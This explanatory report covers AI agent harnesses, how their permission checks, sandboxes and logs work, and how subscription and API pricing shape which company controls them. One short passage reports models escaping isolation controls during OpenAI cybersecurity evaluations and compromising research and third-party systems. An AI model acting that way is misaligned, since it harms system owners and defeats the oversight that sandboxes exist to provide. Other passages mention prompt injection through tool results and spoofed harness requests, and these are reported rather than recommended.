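# How AI pricing structures decide who controls the agent harness and its safeguards

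## What is an agent harness, and how do people pay for one?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. A model alone only produces text. To fix a bug, it needs a program that sends it the task, carries out the actions it specifies and returns the results. This program, called an agent harness or scaffold, also enforces limits on what the agent may do. Vendor harnesses are made by the company that sells the model. They include Claude Code from Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, and Codex from OpenAI. Independent harnesses, such as OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi, are made by other developers. A user can often run the same model in either kind, but not always at the same price.

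Anthropic's glossary distinguishes the harness from the model: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness more precisely, as the software layer between a model and its environment. This excludes the model's weights and whatever the agent works on, such as a company's code. The paper lists eight parts: planning, context and memory, tool interfaces, standing instructions, the sandbox, the permission model, checking and logging, and the software that keeps a long run going.

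The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. The test had only 50 tasks, so the gap was five tasks, and the comparison didn't hold computing power equal. There was also a gap on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, where GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a purpose-built harness and 6.7% in AutoGPT, a general one.

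### One task, step by step

In the worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a programmer gives the agent a small job, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", and waits.

The harness first assembles a prompt around those words. OpenAI's harness does the same, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), lists the prompt's contents: a system message, tool definitions, general instructions, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask permission, any instructions the user keeps on file, the current folder, and finally the user's request. OpenAI's server supplies the system message. The harness supplies the tool definitions and general instructions, so its developers write much of what the model reads before it starts.

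The model answers with a request to run `npm test`, the command that starts the project's tests. The request is only text in a set format, so nothing has run on the programmer's machine yet. The harness checks the request against its permission rules. Claude Code first checks the rules that deny an action, then those that require asking the user, then those that allow it, and applies the first match. A rule can cover a whole tool or a pattern, such as every command that begins with `npm`. If no rule applies, the permission mode determines what happens. The harness may ask the user or pass the request to a classifier, a second model that blocks actions that look risky. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions with the classifier on. If the request is refused, the harness returns a rejection message instead of a result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports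 that it couldn't proceed.

If the request passes, the harness runs the command, sometimes inside a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the files and network addresses the command can reach. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added, and it needs approval for each new network domain. In both Claude Code and Codex, the sandbox covers shell commands. Users can also connect outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, but Bolin notes that Codex doesn't sandbox these tools, which have to enforce their own limits.

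Gertler and colleagues point out that permission checks and sandboxes fail separately, so neither makes the other redundant. An agent can destroy every file in its working folder without leaving the sandbox. Once a program has broken out of the sandbox, even a cautious approval rule can't contain it.

In the example, the command runs and reports three failures. The harness appends this output to the conversation and calls the model again. On the second turn the model reads the code and its tests. On the third it edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. On the fourth it tells the programmer that the bug is gone and requests no tool, so the loop stops. Anthropic sets no default cap on turns or spending, so an open-ended task such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time unless someone sets one. The harness also keeps a transcript log. Claude Code writes each message, tool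 call and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

### Where the safeguards live

Some of the protection in this example comes from the model, which its developer trains to refuse certain requests. The model keeps that training wherever it runs. Other safeguards run on the vendor's servers. When the vendor hosts the model, the harness has to call those servers for every reply, so the vendor can look for signs of misuse and limit how many requests an account sends. The permission checks, the sandbox and the transcript log are part of the harness.

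Switching to another developer's harness changes who controls the harness safeguards, but not the other safeguards. A programmer who switches from Claude Code to OpenCode but still uses Claude from Anthropic's servers keeps the trained refusals and the server-side monitoring. OpenCode's developers now determine the permission checks, the log and the sandbox, if there is one.

The line between harness and vendor isn't perfectly clean, because part of a harness safeguard can run on the vendor's servers. In Claude Code's automatic permission mode, a probe on the server scans tool results for suspicious content, since a web page or file may contain hostile instructions aimed at the agent. The safeguard is still a feature of the harness, and a user who leaves Claude Code loses that mode. A prompt instruction to stay out of a folder is another unclear case because the model may not follow it, whereas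 a deny rule blocks the matching tool call whatever the model writes.

The model's own behavior can also change with the harness. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised some of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. OpenAI then built a test for this behavior. Gertler and colleagues report a preliminary finding from that test: the tendency to compromise systems outside the task can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with a production harness and system prompt instead of the research setup. This is one developer's result on one test, so the size of the reduction may not generalize, but it suggests that safety doesn't depend on the model alone.

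### Tokens and caching

Vendors price model use by the token. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that the model handles as a single number. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Input tokens, which the model reads, cost less than output tokens, which it writes. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

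Agents read far more than they write. At every call, the harness resends the entire conversation with the newest result added at the end. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bug-fixing session in Qwen Code, an open-source harness. If each turn adds *k* tokens, the model reads *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* turns, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the reading.

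Prompt caching removes most of that expense. The vendor stores the computation for a stretch of prompt that the model has already processed and charges much less to reuse it. On Opus 5.5, storing a million tokens for five minutes costs $5, and reusing them costs $0.20, a twentieth of the ordinary input price. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* includes a sample bill of $0.55 for a session on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The session read 940,000 tokens from the cache, wrote 50,000 to it, and used 1,200 ordinary input tokens and 5,300 output tokens. The bill would have been about $3.05 if all the input had been charged at that model's full rate of $3 per million tokens.

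How much of this saving a user sees depends on the harness. The cache works only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Bolin writes that changing the tools, model, working folder, approval mode or sandbox settings partway through a conversation can break the match. So when a user changes the sandbox settings, Codex adds a new description of them at the end of the conversation and leaves the old one unchanged. OpenAI's first support for outside tools listed them in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses.

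Harnesses also differ in how many tokens they use. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 bug-fixing tasks, using the same model throughout. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls, with no statistically significant improvement in the share of bugs fixed. The study covered only one harness and a modest set of tasks, but a user on per-token prices would have paid for the extra tokens.

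### Five ways to pay

Per-token billing is only one way to pay. The table gives a current price for each option, from Anthropic's API price list and *Plans & pricing*.

| Form of payment | What the customer buys | Example, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| API metering | Model calls at a price per token | Claude Opus 5.5: $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens |
| Flat subscription | Usage up to a limit for a fixed monthly price | Claude Pro: $20 a month |
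| API credit | A sum in dollars that comes with a subscription, to spend at API prices | $100 a month with Claude Max, which itself costs $100 |
| Bundled tool | A tool that the vendor runs and sells with the model | Web search: $10 per 1,000 searches, plus tokens |
| Hosted runtime | A harness and sandbox on the vendor's machines | Claude Managed Agents: $0.08 per hour of running time, plus tokens |

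The usage that a flat subscription covers is its included allowance. Anthropic measures it over five-hour and weekly windows. Max gives five times the usage of Pro, and the $200 Ultra plan gives ten times Pro's weekly usage. None of these plans promises a number of tokens. How fast a subscriber reaches the limit depends on the model, the length of the conversations and the size of the files, so the advertised price alone doesn't reveal what a subscriber pays per token. At the limit, the subscriber can wait or buy what Anthropic calls usage credits, which extend the plan at standard API rates. (These are separate from API credits, despite the name.)

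Vendors don't always charge separately for bundled tools. Anthropic bills code execution at $0.05 an hour beyond 1,550 free hours a month, but waives the fee when the request also includes its web search or web fetch tool. When a customer buys a hosted runtime, the vendor runs the loop and the sandbox as well as the model. Hosting costs little compared with the model. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58, including $0.08 for the runtime.

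### Subscription login or API key

The same copy of Claude Code, with the same model and tools, can run on a subscription or on metered API billing, depending on which credential it sends with its requests.

To use a subscription, the user signs in through a browser window that Claude Code opens, and the program stores a credential tied to the subscriber's account. An API key is a secret string that a developer creates in the vendor's console, and the developer's account pays for usage by the token. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, Claude Code gives an API key priority over a subscription login when it finds both. It asks once before using the key in an interactive session, but uses it without asking in a scripted run. Someone who forgets they set a key can therefore pay API rates while signed in to a subscription. Anthropic's *Manage API key environment variables in Claude Code*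 is largely about preventing this mistake.

Anthropic's Agent SDK is a kit for building other programs on Claude Code's loop. According to an October 7, 2026 update to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, usage counts against the monthly API credits when a developer runs the SDK with an API key from a linked account, and against the subscription's limits when the developer signs in with a Claude plan.

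OpenAI similarly includes Codex in every ChatGPT plan and also lets users sign in with an API key. According to OpenAI's *Codex manual* in June 2026, people who used a key paid only for tokens, but they didn't get cloud features such as GitHub code review and got new models later.

Neither credential proves which harness sent a request. The software company Docker makes an agent harness that accepts both kinds for OpenAI's models. Docker's *ChatGPT (OpenAI account)* lists usage under a ChatGPT login as part of the plan, with rate limits, and usage under an API key as pay per token. So a vendor that wants to limit its subscription prices to its own harness also needs a rule about which programs may use the login. Under Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* terms, the login is for ordinary use of Claude Code and the company's other applications, and developers who build products on Claude should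 use API keys.

If a subscription costs less than API access to the same model but works only in the vendor's harness, users who choose on price end up with the vendor's permission checks, sandbox and log. Anyone who prefers another developer's safeguards then has to pay API rates. Price isn't the only factor, since people also choose the harness that solves more of their tasks, and Claude Code leaves many of its permission and sandbox settings to the user. But the companies that set the prices also build harnesses, which raises the question of how far their pricing decides who designs an agent's safeguards.

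## How much cheaper is the vendor's own harness?

For someone who runs coding agents most days, a subscription can cost at least 90% less than buying the same tokens at API prices, but an occasional user can end up paying more. If a plan costs *P* per month and the month's usage would have cost *V* at API prices, the subscriber pays *P*/*V* for each dollar's worth of API usage and breaks even when *V* = *P*.

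In May 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison was paying Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each (*I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, 2026). At API prices, his previous 30 days of usage would have cost $1,199.79 in Claude Code and $980.37 in Codex, according to ccusage, a tool that estimates API costs from the logs on a user's machine. So he paid Anthropic 8.3 cents, and OpenAI 10.2 cents, for each dollar of usage at API prices. He calls himself a moderately heavy user and doesn't run agents day and night.

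Those ratios overstate what he saved. People who pay for every token probably run fewer agents or choose cheaper models, so without the subscriptions he might have spent much less than $2,180. But once he has paid for the month, another task in Claude Code costs nothing extra until he reaches the plan's limit. The same task in an independent harness with an API key costs the full API price, so for a subscriber deciding where to run one more task, the price gap is wider than the monthly average.

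### The value of a full allowance

Willison's figures cover one person's usage, which may be well below what the plans allow. Vendors show subscribers their usage only as a percentage of their limit, so outsiders have to work out what a full allowance is worth.

*The True Price of a Claude Max Weekly Limit (in API Dollars)* estimates how much usage Anthropic's subscriptions include, valued at API prices. It uses data from Botfarm, an open-source program that assigns coding tasks to Claude Code agents. Botfarm's developer recorded the API cost of each task and checked Anthropic's usage meter about once a minute. In late February 2026, $152 of usage took up 28% of the weekly limit on the $100 Max plan, and $253 took up 23% on the $200 plan. Extrapolating from these figures gives about $2,250 of usage a month on the $100 plan and $4,730 on the $200 plan. A subscriber who uses the whole limit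 therefore pays about 4.4 or 4.2 cents, respectively, for each dollar of API usage.

This evidence is weak because it comes from one user, 80 tasks and less than three days of measurement. The first estimate is also slightly inconsistent with its own data: $152 for 28% implies $543 a week, but the calculation uses $523. The developer also used Claude Code by hand on the same account. That used some of the allowance but wasn't counted in the costs, so the true values were probably higher.

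In June the research firm SemiAnalysis ran long agent tasks until it exhausted the weekly limits. TechSpot reported that the firm found a $200 Claude plan could supply about $8,000 of usage a month and a $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000. The Claude figure may reflect a temporary offer, because weekly limits were 50% higher from May 13 under Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). If the tests ran under those limits, the usual maximum was about $5,300 a month, not far from Botfarm's estimate.

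In the autumn, SemiAnalysis used a finer method, described in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026). The testers repeatedly sent prompts that each consumed mostly one type of token, such as output or cache reads, and watched how far the vendor's meter moved. They found that plans weight models and token types in different proportions than API prices do. The value of the same $200 plan therefore depends on the user's models and workload, and a vendor can change the weights without announcing it.

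Parekh (2026) reports some of the test results in *AI*, a newsletter post. A $200 Claude plan supplied about $2,485 worth of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most expensive model, before reaching a separate cap that limits Fable to half the plan. A $200 ChatGPT plan supplied about $2,897 worth of GPT-6 Astra. For the cheaper models that most people use every day, Anthropic's plan was worth about five times as much as OpenAI's.

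| Estimate | Plan | Monthly usage at API prices | Price per API dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison, May, actual use | Claude, $100 | $1,200 | 8.3 cents |
| Willison, May, actual use | ChatGPT, $100 | $980 | 10.2 cents |
| Botfarm, February–March, full limit | Claude, $100 | $2,250 | 4.4 cents |
| Botfarm, February–March, full limit | Claude, $200 | $4,730 | 4.2 cents |
| TechSpot, June, full limit | Claude, $200 | $8,000 | 2.5 cents |
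| TechSpot, June, full limit | ChatGPT, $200 | $14,000 | 1.4 cents |
| Parekh, October, Fable 5.1 up to its cap | Claude, $200 | $2,485 | 8.0 cents or less |
| Parekh, October, GPT-6 Astra only | ChatGPT, $200 | $2,897 | 6.9 cents |

The June and October rows aren't directly comparable because the tests used different models. Part of the drop at OpenAI was real, since the company had just halved the tokens in its $200 plan. But *V* also falls whenever a vendor cuts its API prices, even if the subscriber can do as much work as before. Willison's *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* records such a cut in November, with GPT-6.2 Astra costing 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for input and output and 60% less for cached input.

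The limits have changed again since the October tests. Around October 30 OpenAI doubled the allowances on its $100, $200 and $500 plans, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026), a Chinese technology report. If the doubling applied equally to every model, the $200 plan would supply about $5,800 of Astra at October prices, or 3.5 cents per API dollar. These figures are calculated rather than measured. Anthropic kept its weekly limits but removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), so more of them can get close to the weekly maximum.

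The exact discount is uncertain and any figure will soon be out of date, but by every estimate a heavy user pays about 10 cents or less for usage that would cost a dollar through the API.

### What an API credit adds

Since October, both companies have also included API credits with their larger plans. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists a monthly credit of $100 for the $100 plan and $200 for the $200 plan. Subscribers can spend the credit through an API key, including in an independent harness, but not on interactive sessions in Claude Code. OpenAI's credits also match the prices of its $100, $200 and $500 plans.

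The credit carries no discount, so for $100 a month a subscriber with Willison's habits would get about $1,200 of usage inside Claude Code and $100 of usage elsewhere, a ratio of twelve to one. With the full allowance Botfarm estimated, the ratio would be more than twenty to one.

The credit matters more to people who already pay for API access. Suppose a programmer spends $300 a month on Claude through OpenCode. Subscribing to Max would cost $100 and supply $100 of credit, so the total bill would still be $300, but the programmer could now use Claude Code too. The credit makes it easier to keep using an independent harness, but it also gives that harness's users free access to its main competitor. The credit offsets the full subscription price only for someone who spends all of it, because any unused part expires each month. The $20 Pro plan comes with no credit.

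### Light users and flat-rate bias

Someone who runs an agent once a week may pay more for a subscription than for the tokens alone. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session on Opus 5.5 uses $0.50 of tokens, so a $20 Pro subscriber would need 40 such sessions a month to break even. One session a week uses about $2 of tokens a month.

Larger jobs reach the break-even point sooner. Botfarm's agents wrote, reviewed and corrected each piece of work, and the median task cost $4 to $5 on an older Opus model. Five such tasks would cost at least as much as the $20 Pro fee. Breaking even is much harder with cheap models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both charge $0.10 per million input tokens for shorter prompts, so $20 would buy 200 million input tokens.

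Probably only a minority of subscribers reach their plan's limits. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also said that one person had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model time on a $200 plan. Most subscribers got much less than the maximum, although people may use agents more now that agents are far more capable.

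People often choose a flat price even when paying by use would be cheaper, which economists call flat-rate bias. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) found that members of three American health clubs on a monthly contract paid more than $17 per visit on average, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 per visit. *Paying Too Much and Being Happy About It* (Lambrecht and Skiera, 2006) found several causes of the bias among internet customers, who overestimated how much they would use, wanted insurance against a large bill, and disliked watching the cost rise as they went along.

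These studies are about gyms and internet access, so they can't show how strong the bias is among people who use AI agents. But the wish for insurance seems especially likely to carry over, because an agent may take four turns or hundreds, and the user often can't tell in advance. Botfarm's tasks ranged in cost from about $1 to $13. A programmer who would spend $10 a month on metered calls might reasonably pay $20 to stop thinking about the cost, and would then have a reason to stay in the vendor's harness even though the subscription saves no money.

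### Companies that pay by the token

Large companies mostly don't get the subscription discount. According to Willison, Anthropic's Enterprise plan used to include a typical workday's usage but now costs $20 per person per month plus API prices for all usage. In April 2026 OpenAI began pricing Codex by token use, and as far as Willison could tell, the new rates matched its API prices.

A company that pays a seat fee *s* plus list API prices for usage worth *V* pays (*s* + *V*)/*V* per API dollar, which is always more than a dollar. Anthropic says Claude Code costs enterprise customers an average of about $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 per developer per month, with 90% of users below $30 a day. If those averages exclude the $20 seat fee, the company pays $1.08 to $1.13 per API dollar. A developer with the same usage on an individual $100 plan would pay 40 to 67 cents.

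An independent harness with an API key would cost the API price, slightly less than Claude Code under the Enterprise plan, though that plan's seat fee also covers Anthropic's other applications. Some large customers negotiate rates below the list price, and an administrator can enter those rates in Claude Code so that its cost estimates are correct. A discount that applied only to the vendor's harness would restore some of its price advantage, but the standard Enterprise terms give it none.

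Metering also makes heavy use visible to the people who pay for it. SemiAnalysis reports that Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months, then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month, with exceptions on request. At metered prices, Willison's usage across the two vendors would have exceeded that limit, but he paid $200. Individuals and small teams therefore have a much stronger financial reason to use vendor harnesses than large companies do.

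### Tokens used for the same work

Those comparisons assume that every harness uses the same number of tokens. If an independent harness could do the same job with far fewer tokens, API prices would matter less.

The largest reported difference is in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026). The paper tested three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, with two models on 50 command-line tasks, for a total of 300 attempts. Counting tokens from failed attempts as well, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task with the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, and OpenCode used about 1.15 million. The ratio was about 40 to one with both models. Pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and most of those differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

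The 40-fold gap is probably overstated. Goose's total is about 13,500 tokens per attempt with Qwen, or 750 per turn. A harness that resends its instructions and the whole conversation on every turn should use far more than that. Goose reported only a single total, while the other two harnesses' figures explicitly included cached tokens. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap, but they also argue that the ratio is robust because it uses totals. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK is more reliable because both reported tokens in the same way. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands-SDK with one model and 1.8 times as many with the other.

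A harness's cost also isn't proportional to the number of tokens it uses. If most of the extra tokens are repeated context that the vendor has cached and bills at a discount, a harness that uses 40 times as many tokens costs less than 40 times as much.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured cost directly by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. The main tasks were bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, including the 45 hardest. They also repeated identical runs to measure how much results vary by chance. On those 45 tasks, switching the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%.

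That result weakens some earlier claims about harness quality. For instance, the gap between OpenCode and Cursor with Claude Opus 4.5 could be partly due to chance. Liu and Han found a few real effects, but they depended on the model. OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses' with one Qwen model, and 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's with a DeepSeek model.

How much the harness affected cost depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode and did not solve detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most relevant comparison for a Claude subscriber, the harness made very little difference to cost or results. Claude Code cost $0.42 per attempt, while mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode each cost $0.39. Of the 45 hard tasks, Claude Code solved 36 or 37 in each of three runs, mini-SWE-agent solved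 37, and OpenCode solved 38.

Some of the cost comes from the fixed text, meaning the instructions and tool definitions, that a harness sends with each call. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of it, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. At Opus 5.5's prices, Claude Code's text costs about 8 cents to store in the cache and a third of a cent each time the model rereads it. But less fixed text doesn't always mean a cheaper run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on a typical hard task and Claude Code took 104. The conversation grew with each step, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions.

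*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. On 100 coding tasks, Claude Code and Codex often cost about twice as much as the paper's own two bare harnesses, with similar accuracy. Much of the extra text in Claude Code and Codex concerned the user's experience, such as how to present information in a terminal. The difference from Liu and Han's Opus result may come from the tasks. Stronger models finished many of these tasks in 10 to 15 turns, and fixed instructions make up more of the bill in a short run.

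In longer sessions most of the money goes on rereading. Park and colleagues calculate the cost of one model call as

*C* = *p*<sub>r</sub>*R* + *p*<sub>w</sub>*W* + *p*<sub>u</sub>*U* + *p*<sub>o</sub>*O*

where *R*, *W*, *U* and *O* are the tokens read from the cache, written to the cache, sent without caching and generated as output, and each *p* is the price of that type. Cache reads are the cheapest type, but they recur at every call. On Opus 5.5, a simple file search in a conversation of 100,000 tokens costs 2 cents in cache reads alone. In the longest real-world sessions that the team analyzed, cache reads made up as much as 73% of the total.

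The team then built software that sits between a harness and the model and removes waste by dropping old material from the conversation, shortening tool outputs and helping the agent find files in fewer steps. Cost fell by an average of 23% overall and 19% for Claude Code, and by as much as 35% for some combinations of model and harness. Accuracy fell by about 3% in relative terms, and between 17% and 29% of tasks became more expensive. Savings were larger for document searches than for coding.

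The subscription discount is much larger than any of these differences. To match what Willison paid for his Claude usage, an independent harness on an API key would have to do the same work for a twelfth of the cost. The largest cost difference Liu and Han measured was fourfold, and on Opus 5.5 it was 8%.

### Who gains from a thrifty harness

Under a flat price, the vendor pays for the tokens that a harness wastes. According to SemiAnalysis's June figures, reported by TechSpot, Anthropic's gross margin on its $200 plan fell to zero once a subscriber used about 10% of the allowance, and OpenAI's fell to zero at 5.7%. In both cases, that is about $800 of usage at API prices. If supplying that usage costs the vendor the full $200 subscription price, each dollar of usage at API prices costs it roughly 25 cents.

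Suppose Anthropic made Claude Code 19% cheaper to run, the average saving that Park and colleagues achieved. The API price of Willison's monthly usage would fall by about $228. On a subscription, he would still pay $100 and gain only some extra room under his limit, while Anthropic would save about $57. On an API key, he would save the whole $228. Anthropic would lose that revenue and save the same $57, leaving it $171 worse off unless he spent his savings on more usage.

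Claude Code has both customers on a plan and customers who pay by the token, so Anthropic's incentives conflict. Its usage screen helps people economize by reporting cache misses and, for those on a plan, recommending changes such as shortening a long instruction file. Yet Claude Code cost much more than a bare harness in Park and colleagues' tests, so the incentive to save tokens hasn't produced the leanest possible design. Competition gives a vendor some reason to avoid waste even under metering, because customers can leave if their bills are high.

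The developer of an independent harness doesn't usually pay for the model. Users with an API key pay for any wasted tokens themselves and can switch to a harness that uses fewer. When they log in with a subscription instead, the vendor pays for the wasted tokens, but another company's software determines how many each task uses.

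## How have the rules on using a subscription in outside harnesses changed?

As of December 2026, a Claude subscription's included allowance covers outside programs that run Anthropic's agent loop, but apparently not independent harnesses, which run their own loops. A ChatGPT subscription covers some independent harnesses too. Subscribers with API credits from either company can spend them in most harnesses that accept an API key. Anthropic changed its rules several times during the year, and in May announced a major change that it never put into effect.

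### Anthropic's restrictions, January to April

Claude subscribers could use their plan in OpenCode because it made its requests look like Claude Code's. Anthropic began blocking such requests in early January 2026, VentureBeat reported. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness." Anthropic's abuse filters banned some accounts by mistake, and the company started reversing those bans. OpenCode users could still reach Claude with an API key, paying API prices.

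In February Anthropic added the restriction to its terms. They reserved OAuth tokens, the credentials behind a subscription login, "exclusively for Claude Code and Claude.ai", as quoted by OneClickClaw, a website about running OpenClaw. The current terms also allow the login in Anthropic's other applications.

Some independent harnesses evidently still worked with a Claude login after February, because Anthropic announced another restriction in April. In *Anthropic no longer allowing Claude Code subscriptions to use OpenClaw*, Hacker News user firloop posted the email that Anthropic sent to subscribers. From noon Pacific time on April 4, subscribers could no longer use their included allowance in outside harnesses. To keep using their Claude login there, they had to turn on "extra usage", which Anthropic billed separately. Enforcement began with OpenClaw, a harness for agents that keep working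 in the background, but the policy applied to every outside harness, and Anthropic planned to extend enforcement "shortly".

The April rule therefore changed the price of using outside harnesses rather than banning it. Anthropic also offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance, and refunds for subscribers who wanted to leave. For a heavy user, these offers covered little of the added cost. At the rate Willison was using Claude Code in May, a $100 credit would have lasted two and a half days. Even with the full 30% discount, a subscriber would have paid 70 cents for each dollar of usage at API prices, while Willison was paying about 8 cents inside Claude Code.

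### Outside programs that run Anthropic's loop

The April email concerned harnesses that run their own loop. Other programs look independent to the user but run Anthropic's loop, and Anthropic has billed them differently.

A developer can do this with the Agent SDK or the command `claude -p`, which lets a script or another program run Claude Code non-interactively on a single prompt and collect the answer. In both cases, Anthropic's software assembles the prompt, calls the model and carries out the tool requests, while the outside program controls when the agent starts and how its work is displayed. OpenCode does all of this itself and needs only the model from Anthropic.

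Users of the code editor Zed could easily miss the difference. Zed can display Claude Code through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard way for an editor to communicate with a separate agent program. Someone using Claude this way sees Zed's interface, but Claude Code is still the harness. Zed also has its own agent, which is an independent harness even when it uses the same model.

In May Anthropic announced that it would split each subscription's usage in two from June 15, as Zed explained to its users. Chat and interactive Claude Code sessions would keep the included allowance. The Agent SDK, `claude -p`, Claude Code through ACP and other outside tools would stop using that allowance and draw on a new monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan. Once the credit ran out, subscribers who had turned on extra usage would pay standard API rates.

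This partly reversed the April rule for OpenClaw users. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* described it as Anthropic "bringing back support for outside agent tools", with a separate meter. It was also a large price increase for people who ran scripts on Claude Code. Lydia Hallie, an Anthropic employee, said that subscribers wouldn't pay extra, but The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* pointed out that scripted usage had previously counted against heavily subsidized limits. If a subscriber on the $100 plan ran $1,200 of usage a month entirely through `claude -p`, their bill would have risen from $100 to $1,200, because the credit would have covered only the first $100.

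Many subscribers objected, and some said they were switching to Codex. On June 15, the day the change was due to start, Anthropic suspended it. In a note quoted by Digital Applied (2026), the company told subscribers it was reworking the plan "to better support how users build with Claude subscriptions" and promised notice before any future change.

The suspension left it unclear whether subscriptions covered independent harnesses. Anthropic stated in its public notice that the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and "third-party app usage" all still drew from subscription limits, which could mean that OpenClaw users had their included allowance back. But the notice is on a help page about the Agent SDK, so "third-party app" may mean only an app built with that kit. Anthropic also wrote that nothing had changed. If the May plan would have restored support for outside harnesses, suspending it should have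 left the April rule in place.

Anthropic kept this rule for the Agent SDK and `claude -p` in its next notice, the October 7 update that announced the API credits. The update doesn't mention independent harnesses.

| Date in 2026 | Agent SDK and `claude -p`, with a Claude login | Independent harness, with a Claude login |
|---|---|---|
| From April 4 | Included allowance | Extra usage, billed separately |
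| Planned for June 15, then suspended | Monthly credit, then API rates | Monthly credit, then API rates |
| From June 15 | Included allowance | Probably unchanged since April |
| From October 7 | Included allowance | No change announced |

Independent harnesses therefore most likely get no included allowance from Anthropic in December. An API key is the safer way to use one, because Anthropic's current terms don't allow the Claude login in outside harnesses. The April email did allow it for people who paid for extra usage. Under the current terms, a programmer's own script can use the allowance, but a company shouldn't build a product that depends on its customers' Claude logins, even if the product runs on the Agent SDK.

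This gives price-conscious subscribers a reason to use Anthropic's agent loop even inside another company's application. An editor's developer can design the interface, but subscribers get the cheap usage only when Anthropic's software runs the agent.

Paying API prices doesn't guarantee access either. VentureBeat recounts that in June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf had to ask users for their own API keys until Anthropic restored access for Windsurf's paying customers weeks later. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access, and in January 2026 xAI staff lost access to Claude through the code editor Cursor. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI and xAI are rival AI developers, but the ban could also affect companies that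 make harnesses, since Anthropic makes one too.

### OpenAI's support for outside harnesses

OpenAI instead began allowing subscribers to use their plans in outside harnesses. Soon after Anthropic's January block, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, announced that he was working with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans in OpenCode. By May, OpenClaw users could also sign in with a ChatGPT account.

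Zed added support for ChatGPT subscriptions in the same month that Anthropic announced its separate credit. Users could sign in from the editor's model menu and use the subscription in Zed itself. They could also run Codex through ACP or in a terminal, or supply an API key. Anthropic planned to charge API rates even when Zed was only displaying Claude Code, while OpenAI let subscribers use their included allowance in Zed without running Codex.

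Most of the evidence for OpenAI's policy at this stage came from public statements. Manifest, a software company, cites posts by chief executive Sam Altman and the description of an OpenAI program for open-source developers. The program supports people who code in "the tools they prefer", and OpenAI names OpenCode, Cline, Pi and OpenClaw as examples. Manifest points out that none of these statements is a contract. A subscriber who built a workflow around OpenCode had good reason to expect continued access, but OpenAI had not promised it.

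OpenAI introduced a more formal arrangement at its developer conference on September 29 by extending its "Sign in with ChatGPT" login button. The button had started to appear on other companies' websites in July, and OpenAI announced it with six partners on August 2, according to Firerun's *Supabase Now Lets You Sign In With ChatGPT* (2026). At that point it only identified the user, like a Google login on a shopping site. The September change let some partners' products also use the subscriber's included allowance.

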